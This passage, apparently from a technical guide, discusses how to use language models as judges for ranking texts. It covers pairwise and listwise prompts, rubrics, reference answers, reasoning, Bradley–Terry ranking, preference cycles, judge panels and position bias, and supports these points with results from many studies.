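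Judges often favour a completion because of its position, so the program should ask about each pair in both orders. If the answers conflict, the program can still choose by averaging the judge's probabilities. Suppose the judge gives one explanation a 90% chance of being clearer when it comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second. The average is 65%, which favours that explanation. When Wang and colleagues allowed Llama 3.1 8B to declare ties, averaging the probabilities before taking a verdict raised its accuracy on MT-Bench from 57.5% to 78.1%.

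Pairwise comparison can detect differences that separate scores miss. Landesberg had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of replies that it had also scored separately. The scores tied in 59.8% of pairs, while the direct comparisons tied in 3.9%. GPT-5's scores tied in 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed. When it compared these replies directly, it named a winner in nearly all of the pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Pairwise comparison would probably have a smaller advantage over expected scores, since Landesberg used the single numbers that GPT-5 wrote.

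A choice cannot show whether either text is good enough. If both explanations baffle patients, one of them still wins.

### Ranking several at once

A listwise prompt shows the judge the whole set:

> These six texts answer the same question. Rank them from easiest to hardest for an adult with no medical training to understand. Ignore length and factual errors. Answer with the six letters only, easiest first. Question: {question} Texts A to F: {six completions}

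Wang and colleagues tested ranked lists with GPT-4o, giving it six MT-Bench completions at a time. One such call replaces 30 pairwise calls, because six completions make 15 pairs and each pair needs two orders. When asked for the ranking directly, GPT-4o matched the human choice in 86.8% of pairs. When it first worked through all 15 pairs in the same answer, agreement fell to 83.7%. But the direct ranking was the most sensitive to the order of the completions in the prompt, so a developer should repeat it with the completions shuffled.

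Long texts can make a ranked list unworkable. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongJudgeBench, which includes a task of ranking four scientific surveys. The surveys average 28,758 tokens each, so the four take up about 115,000 tokens before any rubric or reference is added. In some of the paper's tests, the prompt exceeded the model's limit and the judge returned nothing.

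### Which form is most accurate

The tests by Wang and colleagues also allow a direct comparison of scores and choices. They include a hybrid form in which the judge sees both completions and scores each one. The table gives percentage accuracy on the MT-Bench comparisons where all the human voters agreed. The first figure in each cell is for judges that wrote a brief explanation before answering, and the second for judges that answered at once.

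| Judge | Separate scores | Two scores in one prompt | Choice of winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.6 / 83.2 | 86.3 / 86.8 | 87.3 / 85.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.7 / 81.5 | 82.3 / 81.2 | 80.0 / 76.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.6 / 74.0 | 80.0 / 80.4 | 73.5 / 65.5 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 72.1 / 81.6 | 78.3 / 80.9 | 75.4 / 33.4 |

GPT-4o did better when it saw both completions. The smaller judges had trouble naming a winner, and Prometheus 2 did much worse than chance when it had to answer immediately, although its developers trained it specifically for judging. Asking for two scores in one prompt avoided this problem. Every judge's best result with this hybrid form was within a point of its best result with any form in the table, so the hybrid is a sensible starting point for a small open-weight judge.

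These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer small models may handle direct choices better. The human votes also reflect overall preference, so the forms could rank differently for clarity or coherence alone.

### What a rubric adds

LongJudgeBench shows how much the rest of the prompt matters. Chen and colleagues built it from six datasets of texts that average 9,250 tokens, compared with 194 for the completions in MT-Bench. Two of the datasets contain research reports, and the others contain scientific surveys, creative writing, medical reviews and long solutions to problems with a correct answer. Experts supplied the reference judgements.

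Each judge used a plain prompt, a prompt with a rubric, one with a reference answer, and one with both. The first four result columns in the table give average accuracy in per cent, excluding creative writing, which has no reference answers. The last column gives accuracy on creative writing with the plain prompt.

| Judge | Plain | Rubric | Reference | Both | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
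| Qwen3-32B | 53.5 | 55.2 | 59.1 | 60.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning first | 47.4 | 49.0 | 54.8 | 54.5 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.0 | 62.1 | 67.4 | 62.5 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8 | 41.7 | 47.4 | 55.5 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.0 | 52.5 | 47.9 | 45.5 | 52.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.8 | 58.0 | 66.5 | 64.3 | 58.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 65.0 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 59.4 | 62.3 | 61.2 | 59.4 | 55.9 |

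Guessing would score about 50% on most of the tasks, but some results are far below that. GPT-5.2 got 15.5% on the structure of surveys when it had both a rubric and a reference. Chen and colleagues count a failed call as an error and a tie as correct only if the experts also had a tie, so the lowest figures probably reflect failed calls and ties more than poor judgement.

The effect of a rubric varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On one set of research reports, a rubric improved all eight judges and raised their mean accuracy from 54.8% to 70.8%. On the surveys, where experts had ranked structure and content separately, a rubric raised mean accuracy on structure from 54.5% to 61.8% but lowered it on content from 58.1% to 49.4%. All eight judges got worse on content, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 78.5% to 60.6%. All eight also got worse on the medical reviews.

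This may be because a rubric replaces the criteria the judge would otherwise use, so it helps only if it describes what the experts valued. A team can check this by running the judge with and without its rubric on the same labelled texts.

Rubrics made little difference to the judges' accuracy on creative writing, where the experts' choices depended on qualities such as style and emotional effect. Accuracy fell slightly for six judges, stayed the same for one and rose only for GPT-5.2. The average over all judges was 57.8%. Order effects explain only part of this low accuracy. Kimi-K2.6's choice changed on only 10.6% of pairs when the texts swapped places, yet its accuracy was 55.9%.

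Long texts can also mislead a judge about relevance. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The completion ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly on general features of the software, and spent only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. A relevance rubric could guard against this by telling the judge to identify the user's central question and then score how well the text answers it.

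### Reversing the scale

A rubric works only if the judge pays attention to what each score means. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this by turning the scale upside down. They changed "5 = Excellent" to "1 = Excellent", reversed the other labels in the same way and left the criteria alone. They then converted each reversed score s back to the usual direction:

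converted score = 6 − s

A judge that follows the labels should reach the same result in both directions. But judges also vary when nothing changes, so the researchers ran the original prompt a second time and measured the extra disagreement:

Δ = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between a normal and a reversed run

On SummEval, Gemma 4 31B repeated its scores 97.7% of the time but matched them only 80.8% of the time after the reversal, so Δ was 16.9 points. Qwen3.5 27B had a similar match rate after the reversal, 77.9%, but its Δ was only 2.7 points because it repeated its scores only 80.6% of the time. GPT-4o-mini had the largest Δ on SummEval, at 24.9 points.

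Across seven judges and five benchmarks, Δ was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations and above 2 points in 30. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their largest Δ on coherence or relevance and their smallest on consistency. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that a judge can check consistency against the article but must rate coherence and relevance from an overall impression, which leaves more room for its habits in choosing numbers to affect the score. This explanation does not fit every criterion they tested.

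As a remedy, they averaged the normal score and the converted score. On the two benchmarks with graded human ratings, agreement with people improved in 13 of 14 cases, although the rank correlation rose by at most 0.04. Averaging any two runs reduces ties and random variation, which may explain some of the improvement. To avoid doubling the number of judge calls, a team could instead reverse the scale once on a small sample and use the result to choose a judge.

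### Reference answers and source texts

Reference answers help most when there is one correct answer. On the LongJudgeBench task of checking final answers, a reference raised mean accuracy from 54.9% to 81.7%. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to accept wrong answers when they had no reference. Adding a reference changed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human judgements on the subset that people had checked.

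A judge without an answer key can also be too strict. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) used questions whose answers were statistics about solar cell research. Without the answer key, Claude Opus rejected 30.7% of the correct answers because it could not verify the numbers.

A judge given a reference answer may not follow it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones that contradicted what the judges had learned in training. The judges did not follow these references consistently, which made their scores unreliable.

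References are riskier for tasks with many acceptable answers. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had judges look for errors in news summaries. Showing the judges the source article increased their precision, the share of reported errors that were real. Also showing them a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. A good summary can include a true fact that the reference omits, and the judges may have mistaken such differences for errors. The same problem could affect judgments of relevance, since two good summaries of an article may select different points.

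Giving the judge the source text usually helps more than giving it a reference. Kumar and colleagues describe a chatbot that had three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house. One gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, but the chatbot told the user that the passages did not settle the cost. A judge given only this reply found no error in three runs, but it caught the error when it was also given the passages. The judge may not need the whole source. In their tests, it kept 98% of its ability to find errors when given only the most relevant 11%.

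### Reasoning before the verdict

Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench with this mode on and off. They also gave the judges a rubric or a reference with reasoning off. These are the accuracies of the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, in per cent:

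| Type of pair | Plain | Rubric | Reference | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1 | 93.2 | 95.1 | 96.1 |
| Difficult chat | 60.1 | 68.9 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 95.3 | 90.0 | 87.7 |
| Mathematics and code | 77.1 | 78.5 | 85.7 | 96.1 |

Reasoning raised the average by 10.5 points and took 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation. Most of the gain came from difficult chat, mathematics and code. A rubric worked better for safety, where the judge had to apply a specific policy.

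Ordinary chat comes closest to judging relevance and clarity. Reasoning raised accuracy there by only one point, but accuracy was already so high that it could hardly rise further. The smaller models gained more. Reasoning raised the 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 64.0% to 83.0% and the 1.7-billion-parameter model's from 86.5% to 93.0%. But on difficult chat, the smallest model stayed below 50% even with reasoning.

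*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) describes a similar pattern in individual cases. Reasoning helped when the judge had to verify something, such as the steps of a calculation. It made little difference when the better answer was obvious, and it sometimes led the judge to consider irrelevant factors.

Reasoning has mixed results on more subjective tasks. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, it raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on creative writing from 61.6% to 63.9% with a plain prompt, which could be chance. Over all tasks and settings, the model's average accuracy fell from 57.6% to 52.5% with reasoning. It fell most on the surveys, by 15 points for structure and 17 for content. The survey prompts were already the longest, so the judge may have run out of room for its reasoning. Bavaresco (2025) compared judges with people on more than 70,000 examples from many tasks and found that asking for reasoning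 did not reliably improve agreement.

Reasoning can also cancel the benefit of expected scores. Once a model has written that a completion is confusing, it puts nearly all its probability on one low score, so the expected score adds little information beyond that single score. When GPT-4o scored MT-Bench completions separately, the standard deviation of its score probabilities was 11.6% of the scale without reasoning and 4.1% with it. Across the four judges that Wang and colleagues tested, expected scores were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. Running the reasoning several times and averaging the final scores can restore some of the lost detail, but each extra run takes more compute.

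## Turning pairwise choices into a ranking

Suppose the hospital has 16 versions of an explanation of one medicine and wants to rank them by clarity. Sixteen completions make 120 pairs, and asking the judge about each pair in both orders takes 240 calls. With 100 completions it would take 9,900. The hospital needs a way to combine the judge's choices into a single ranking, and probably a way to do it with fewer calls.

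### Win rates and the Bradley–Terry model

The simplest summary of pairwise choices is each completion's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Win rate works well when every completion is compared with every other one. When the judge sees only some of the pairs, a completion can get a high win rate because it was compared with weak ones.

The Bradley–Terry model takes the opponents into account. It gives each completion i a strength sᵢ and assumes that

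P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

A program then finds the strengths that make the judge's choices most probable. Suppose A beats B in 8 of 10 comparisons, or odds of 4 to 1, and B beats C in 7 of 10, or odds of about 2.33 to 1. In this model the odds multiply, so A's odds against C are 4 × 2.33, or about 9.3 to 1. The model predicts that A would beat C about 90% of the time, although the judge has never compared them.

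That prediction assumes that a single number describes each completion, whichever completion it is compared with, and that each result is independent evidence. Ten answers from one judge about the same two texts violate the second assumption, because a judge that nearly always repeats its answer can turn a slight preference into a 10–0 record.

Another problem is that the estimated strength of a completion that wins every comparison rises without limit, because a higher strength always fits the results better. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, prevent this by adding half an imaginary win for each completion in every pair they compared. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, enter the judge's probability for each choice instead of a whole win, and report that this makes the strengths more accurate.

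If the judge compares every pair equally often, win rates and Bradley–Terry strengths give the same ranking. Bradley–Terry is more useful when some pairs are missing. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes a comparison in which the two methods performed almost identically with all pairs, but Bradley–Terry was slightly and consistently better with a subset.

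### Preference cycles

A judge's choices may not fit any ranking. It could find explanation A clearer than B because A has shorter sentences, B clearer than C because B defines its terms, and C clearer than A because C gives an example. Each choice is defensible, but together they form a cycle. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these choices would give all three explanations the same strength, and a reader who saw only the strengths would mistake the cycle for a three-way tie.

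Gupta and Kumar, whose prediction sets came up earlier, also looked for cycles on SummEval. They took 30 articles with 8 summaries each and had the same four judges compare every pair of summaries three times on each criterion. Eight summaries contain 56 groups of three, and random choices would make a quarter of those groups cyclic. These are the results for coherence:

| Judge | Groups of three that form a cycle | Articles with at least one cycle |
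|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 50.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 50.0% |

Gupta and Kumar argue that the models are seriously inconsistent on individual articles despite the low rates in the middle column. For Llama, the two columns largely agree, because if each of the 56 groups had a 0.8% chance of forming a cycle, about 36% of articles would contain at least one by luck alone. For Mistral, the same calculation gives 90%, far above the observed 50%, so its cycles must be concentrated in fewer articles. On the worst article, 17 of the 56 groups were cyclic, more than random choices would produce on average.

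The researchers then tried to repair the rankings by reversing the smallest number of verdicts that would remove every cycle. Compared with plain win rates, this raised the rank correlation with human judgements from 0.571 to 0.643 for Llama, lowered it from 0.714 to 0.643 for GPT-4o-mini and left the other two unchanged. With only 8 systems to rank, each of these changes amounts to one pair of systems swapping places. Mistral's correlation was 0.071 under all five ranking methods they tried, so the low correlation came from its verdicts rather than the ranking method.

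The sample is small, and position bias may have caused some of the cycles, since three questions about a pair cannot be split evenly between its two orders. Xu and colleagues balanced the orders and counted the instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday instructions, on which a judge's preferences among three models were inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo was inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions when the models were far apart in quality and 8.5% when all three were close. GPT-3.5 Turbo was inconsistent on 21 to 23% however far apart the models were, which is not much better than choosing at random.

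Cycles among nearly equal completions do limited damage, because any order of them is almost right. *Pair Difficulty Matters* argues more generally that the comparisons causing most inconsistency often matter least for recovering the human ranking. A cycle among the top three explanations matters more when the hospital wants only the best one. The hospital could then ask a person to choose among the three.

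### Asking about fewer pairs

The table shows what the main shortcuts would cost for the 16 explanations.

| Method | Pairs | Calls with both orders | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 120 | 240 | Full ranking |
| Mergesort | 49 at most | 98 at most | Full ranking if there are no cycles |
| Partial set, five comparisons per completion | 40 | 80 | Approximate ranking |
| Knockout tournament | 15 | 30 | A winner |
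| One fixed comparison completion | 15 | 30 | A better group and a worse group |

The last method is standard for ranking models. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, compare every model with one fixed model, often called the anchor or baseline. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as anchors. Five open-weight judges compared every pair of models on 750 prompts, and the researchers checked how closely the ranking from each anchor matched the ranking from all pairs.

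With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, using the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B as the anchor produced a ranking that had a Kendall's tau of 0.957 with the full ranking. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models, gave the lowest tau, 0.818. Weak anchors also did poorly.

In the hospital's example, if the fixed text is the eighth best of the 16, it loses to 7 of the others and beats 8, so the results separate 56 of the 105 pairs among those 15 texts. If the fixed text is the best, the results separate none of them. In the experiment, o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those comparisons did not show how the other models ranked against each other.

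Even the best anchor cannot separate many of the texts on any one prompt. The method can still rank models, because different prompts separate different models, but it ranks completions to a single prompt poorly unless the judge also rates how large each difference is.

A bad choice of anchor can hurt the ranking as much as a bad choice of judge. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used human rankings from Chatbot Arena as the standard, tau differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst anchor, depending on the judge. It differed by 0.18 between the best and worst of the five judges when all pairs were compared. They found that a pilot with 10 prompts was enough to identify the least useful anchors. For two or three models, they recommend comparing all pairs, which takes no more comparisons than using an outside anchor.

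Sorting procedures save judge calls by inferring some results from others. If A beats B and B beats C, mergesort places A above C without comparing them. Wang and colleagues point out that this inference is unreliable when the judge's preferences form cycles, because the judge might have preferred C to A. Sorting also makes few redundant comparisons, so one wrong verdict can put a completion several places too low.

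*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) sorts models using fewer test items per comparison and accounts for the risk of error in each comparison. Its analysis measures the resulting order against the one the same procedure would produce if every comparison were correct. This covers chance errors, but if the true winners form a cycle, the order still depends on the procedure.

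If only the top places matter, a partial sort is enough. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) describes a sliding-window method that moves along the list comparing neighbours. One pass through 16 completions takes 15 comparisons and moves the winner to the top. Each further pass determines the next place.

The other option is to compare a selection of pairs and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the results. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) did this with academic papers and recovered a good ranking from less than 2% of all possible pairs. A small set needs a larger share. For 1,000 papers, 2% of the pairs is about 10,000 comparisons, with each paper appearing in about 20. For 16 completions, it is about two comparisons, which would leave most of the completions unjudged. The selected pairs also have to link all the completions together, because a Bradley–Terry model cannot place separate groups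 on one scale.

The pairs can also be chosen as results come in. To add a model to an existing leaderboard, Xu and colleagues match it against models whose current strengths are close to its own. With 20 models on the leaderboard, the new model needs 5 opponents instead of 20. They report rankings nearly identical to those from a full tournament. Rankings from the full tournament agreed better with Chatbot Arena than rankings based on a fixed baseline did, with a tau of 0.863 compared with 0.821.

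### Asking the same question again

A judge can give different verdicts on the same pair of completions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of completions 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the most common verdict. The median was 4 to 6%, because most pairs were fairly stable and about a quarter were very unstable.

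These figures are probably higher than a typical user would see. Yagubyan chose completions of similar quality and shuffled their order between runs, so the changes include the effects of position bias. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and setting it to zero reduced the disagreement to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and it took a majority of 11 runs to reach 95%. This measures how consistent a judge is, not whether it is correct. If a judge picks the completion with more jargon in 70% of runs, the majority of 11 runs will pick it even more often.

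Ayyagari kept the order fixed and the temperature at zero in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026). Four judges each compared the completions of 10 models with those of a fixed baseline, and repeated each comparison 10 times. The chance that two runs gave different verdicts ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was about 5%. Only an eighth of Gemini's Arena-Hard verdicts changed between runs, but on those, two runs disagreed 40% of the time.

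Most of this instability disappeared in the overall ranking. Gemini's ranking had the same top model, top three and top five in all 10 runs, although two models in the middle sometimes swapped places. Sonnet 4.5 was less consistent, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of the comparisons between runs.

Repeating every question is rarely the best use of a budget for ranking models. On Arena-Hard, 6 of the 9 gaps between neighbouring models in Gemini's ranking were too small to distinguish from chance. Ayyagari calculated that a judge with no randomness would have left the same 6 unresolved. The main limit was the number of prompts, so adding prompts would help more than repeating questions. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that variation between runs was about as large as the typical difference between neighbouring models, and it recommends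 reading rankings as broad tiers.

The hospital has only one prompt and cannot add more. It can repeat comparisons only for the pairs that need it, such as those where the judge preferred a different completion when their order was swapped.

### Panels of judges

Another way to use extra calls is to ask several judges and take a majority vote. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

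0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

The gain from 80% to 89.6% requires the three judges' mistakes to be independent. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured how strongly a judge's errors are correlated across repeated votes. Each judge voted several times, with some randomness in its answers, on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for models from the Chinese company MiniMax. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

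That model is an odd test of voting, because it was right less than half the time and independent votes would have made its majority worse. The comparison across all the juries is more useful. Predictions of jury accuracy that assumed independent votes were typically off by 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 on a second dataset. A formula that allowed for the correlation reduced these errors to 0.8 and 0.4. For three judges that are each right 80% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.7, the same formula predicts that the majority will be right 80.5% of the time, half a point more than a single judge.

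Mixing models from different companies should make the errors less alike, but Yang and colleagues found that mixed juries also did worse than independence would predict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on this. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they carry as much information as

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent judges. Kohli's panel had nine judges from seven model families, and their task was to say whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never take the total above 2.6. On RewardBench, which is closer to ranking completions, the nine were worth 2.0.

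The panel was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous items, since answers were scored against the majority label of 100 people, who often disagreed with each other.

A panel is still useful when nobody knows which judge is best. Kohli identified the best judge by comparing all nine with human labels, but a team without labels could easily pick a worse one. *Who can we trust?* (2026) proposes estimating each judge's reliability instead of counting all votes equally, but in Kohli's tests, weighted voting and a similar method recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers. Labelling a small sample to find one good judge will often help more than adding several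 more judges.

### Ranking systems and ranking completions

A judge can be unreliable on individual pairs and still rank whole systems correctly. Suppose system A gives the better completion on 60% of prompts and the judge picks the better completion 70% of the time. The judge will then choose A on

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

of the prompts. Over 1,000 prompts, random variation in this figure is about 1.6 percentage points, so A will almost certainly finish ahead. The judge was wrong about 300 individual pairs, but most of its errors cancelled out.

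The errors cancel only if they do not favour one system. If the judge's bias towards B's style shifts 5% of all verdicts to B, A's share falls to 49% and the ranking is wrong. Using more prompts would not correct the ranking, but would make it look more certain.

Han and Kim show that this happens with current models. Five judges compared completions from nine systems on 4,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with a vote from the person who wrote the prompt. In the table, tau compares each judge's ranking of the systems with the voters' ranking. The voters had a clear preference in 23 pairs of systems, and the last column counts how many of those pairs the judge did not reliably agree with them on at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts.

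| Judge | Kappa with individual votes | Tau with the voters' ranking | Pairs of systems not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 1 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 1 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 8 of 23 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 16 of 23 |
| Majority of all five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 3 of 23 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku agreed only weakly with individual votes, but their rankings were close to the voters', and 25 verdicts per pair were usually enough. Part of the weak agreement comes from the scoring. The study left out prompts on which people had declared a tie, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement. Individual votes are also noisy, which lowers agreement further.

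Luna's scores show how the averaging fails. On a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, Luna scored Anthropic's three systems 0.245 higher than the voters did. The voters had ranked those systems last, so this one preference put most of the ranking out of order. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, and Han and Kim cannot tell whether the model or the setting caused this. The results also measure agreement with popular taste. Opus and Sonnet may have ranked the systems differently because they gave more weight to correctness, which the study did not test.

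Checking one judge against another gives limited protection against errors. Haiku and Flash-Lite came from different companies and agreed on the direction of all 23 pairs, including the one they both got wrong. Requiring Haiku and Luna to agree removed most of Luna's errors but left a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs. Without human votes, a team would not know which of these situations it was in.

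Ranking the completions to a single prompt is harder, because errors can't cancel out across prompts. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge did poorly at picking the best of four replies by score. Ranking the replies by pairwise wins instead raised the judge's share of the possible gain from 20.7% to 51.3% on 3,741 prompts, although hardly any of them had results for all six pairs. In a stricter test with every pair and a fixed budget, pairwise ranking did worse than scoring for both GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

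A better judge may help more than a different method. On a sample of 500 prompts, scores from GPT-5.2 captured 69% of the possible gain, while those from the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B captured 19%.

Ranking completions is hardest when they all come from the same model, as they do in best-of-N selection. In a pilot with 24 prompts, Landesberg found a correlation of 0.70 between the judge's scores and the reference scores across all replies, which most teams would consider good. Yet the judge picked the best of four replies only 27.4% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. The pilot is very small and its reference scores came from GPT-5.2, but a team that plans to use a judge this way should test it on several of its own model's completions for the same prompt.

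## Testing the judge for order, length and self-preference biases

Unlike random errors, a bias towards one kind of completion does not average out over many comparisons. Researchers have concentrated on three such biases: a preference for the completion in a particular position, for the longer completion, and for the judge's own writing.

### Position bias

Swapping the order of two completions cannot change which one is clearer, so a judge that changes its choice after a swap must be wrong in at least one of the two orders. A developer can detect this without human ratings by showing the judge every pair in both orders and computing two numbers. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes. Position bias is how far the share of all verdicts favoring the completion shown first is from one half.

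Here are two invented judges that each compare 100 pairs in both orders, making 200 verdicts:

| Result | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Same completion wins both times | 80 pairs | 80 pairs |
| First place wins both times | 18 pairs | 10 pairs |
| Second place wins both times | 2 pairs | 10 pairs |
| Flip rate | 20% | 20% |
| Verdicts for first place | 116 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Position bias | 0.08 | 0 |

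Judge Y has no overall preference for either position, but its verdict depends on the order in a fifth of the pairs. To detect this, a developer needs both the judge's overall position preference and the share of pairs where swapping the order changes the verdict.

Norman and colleagues ran this audit on MT-Bench with their 21 judges, with reasoning switched off or limited where a model offered it. Position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the open-weight Qwen 3 8B. For 17 of the judges they also measured flip rates and repeatability, which is Krippendorff's alpha between three to five runs of the same questions. These are some of the results:

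| Judge | Position bias | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Repeatability, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.888 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0.037 | 5.2% | 11.5% | 0.947 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 0.954 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 8.8% | 18.8% | 0.916 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
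| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |

Qwen 3 8B gave the most consistent answers of any judge in the group when shown the same completions repeatedly in the same order, and it also had the largest position bias. A judge that always picked the first completion would be perfectly consistent on this test, regardless of the completions' content. Swapping the order is therefore necessary to check whether the judge's answer depends on that content.

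Ayyagari found that verdicts can change between identical runs, so some flips would have happened without a swap in order. This may account for part of MiniMax M2.7's 18.1% flip rate, but hardly for Qwen's.

The flip rates are a safer guide than the position bias figures. If a judge names a winner every time, its position bias can be at most half its flip rate, because only flipped pairs move the first completion's share of verdicts away from one half. Nine of the 17 judges exceed that limit, and Qwen's bias is about equal to its flip rate. Ties are a likely reason. A judge that calls 20% of pairs a tie and splits the rest evenly gives 40% of its verdicts to the first completion, which looks like a bias of 0.1 even though the judge doesn't prefer either position.

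### Close pairs and the layout of the prompt

Flip rates can be much higher than these when the completions are close in quality. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models summarise 200 Guardian science articles, with every summary held to about the same length. Four judges then picked the better summary in each pair, with no ties allowed. Their flip rates ranged from 24% to 53%, compared with an average of 10% in the MT-Bench audit.

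Zarei and colleagues suggest that a judge falls back on position when it has to choose but detects no clear difference. The evidence for this is incomplete. The pairs that flipped were hardly more similar in content than the others (average similarity 0.876 versus 0.868), but two summaries can differ in content and still be equally good, so this does not rule the explanation out.

The direction of the bias depended on the layout of the prompt. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second on 1%. When the article came after the summaries, DeepSeek V3.1 picked the first in both orders on 7% and the second on 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

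A bias may also differ from one task to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of only 0.041 on MT-Bench. On SummEval, however, it chose the same position in both orders on 795 pairs, and that position was the second on 794 of them, according to *BayesJudge* (2026). A team should therefore run the swap test with its own prompt and its own kind of text.

Some researchers test for position bias with two identical texts, since any preference between them must come from the order. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found a bias of at most 0.04 in five judges this way and called position bias negligible. But the test can miss a large bias, because a judge may recognise that the texts are identical and declare a tie. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, gave Llama 3.1 8B 40 pairs of identical texts, and it declared every pair a tie. When they gave it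 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, it chose the same position in both orders on 58 of them.

The order of the rubric can affect the result even when completions are scored one at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings made using a fixed rubric order with rankings balanced over different orders. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge in the study, the top-ranked completion differed between the two in 21 to 38% of cases. Shuffling the rubric for each call is an easy remedy.

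### What to do with a flipped verdict

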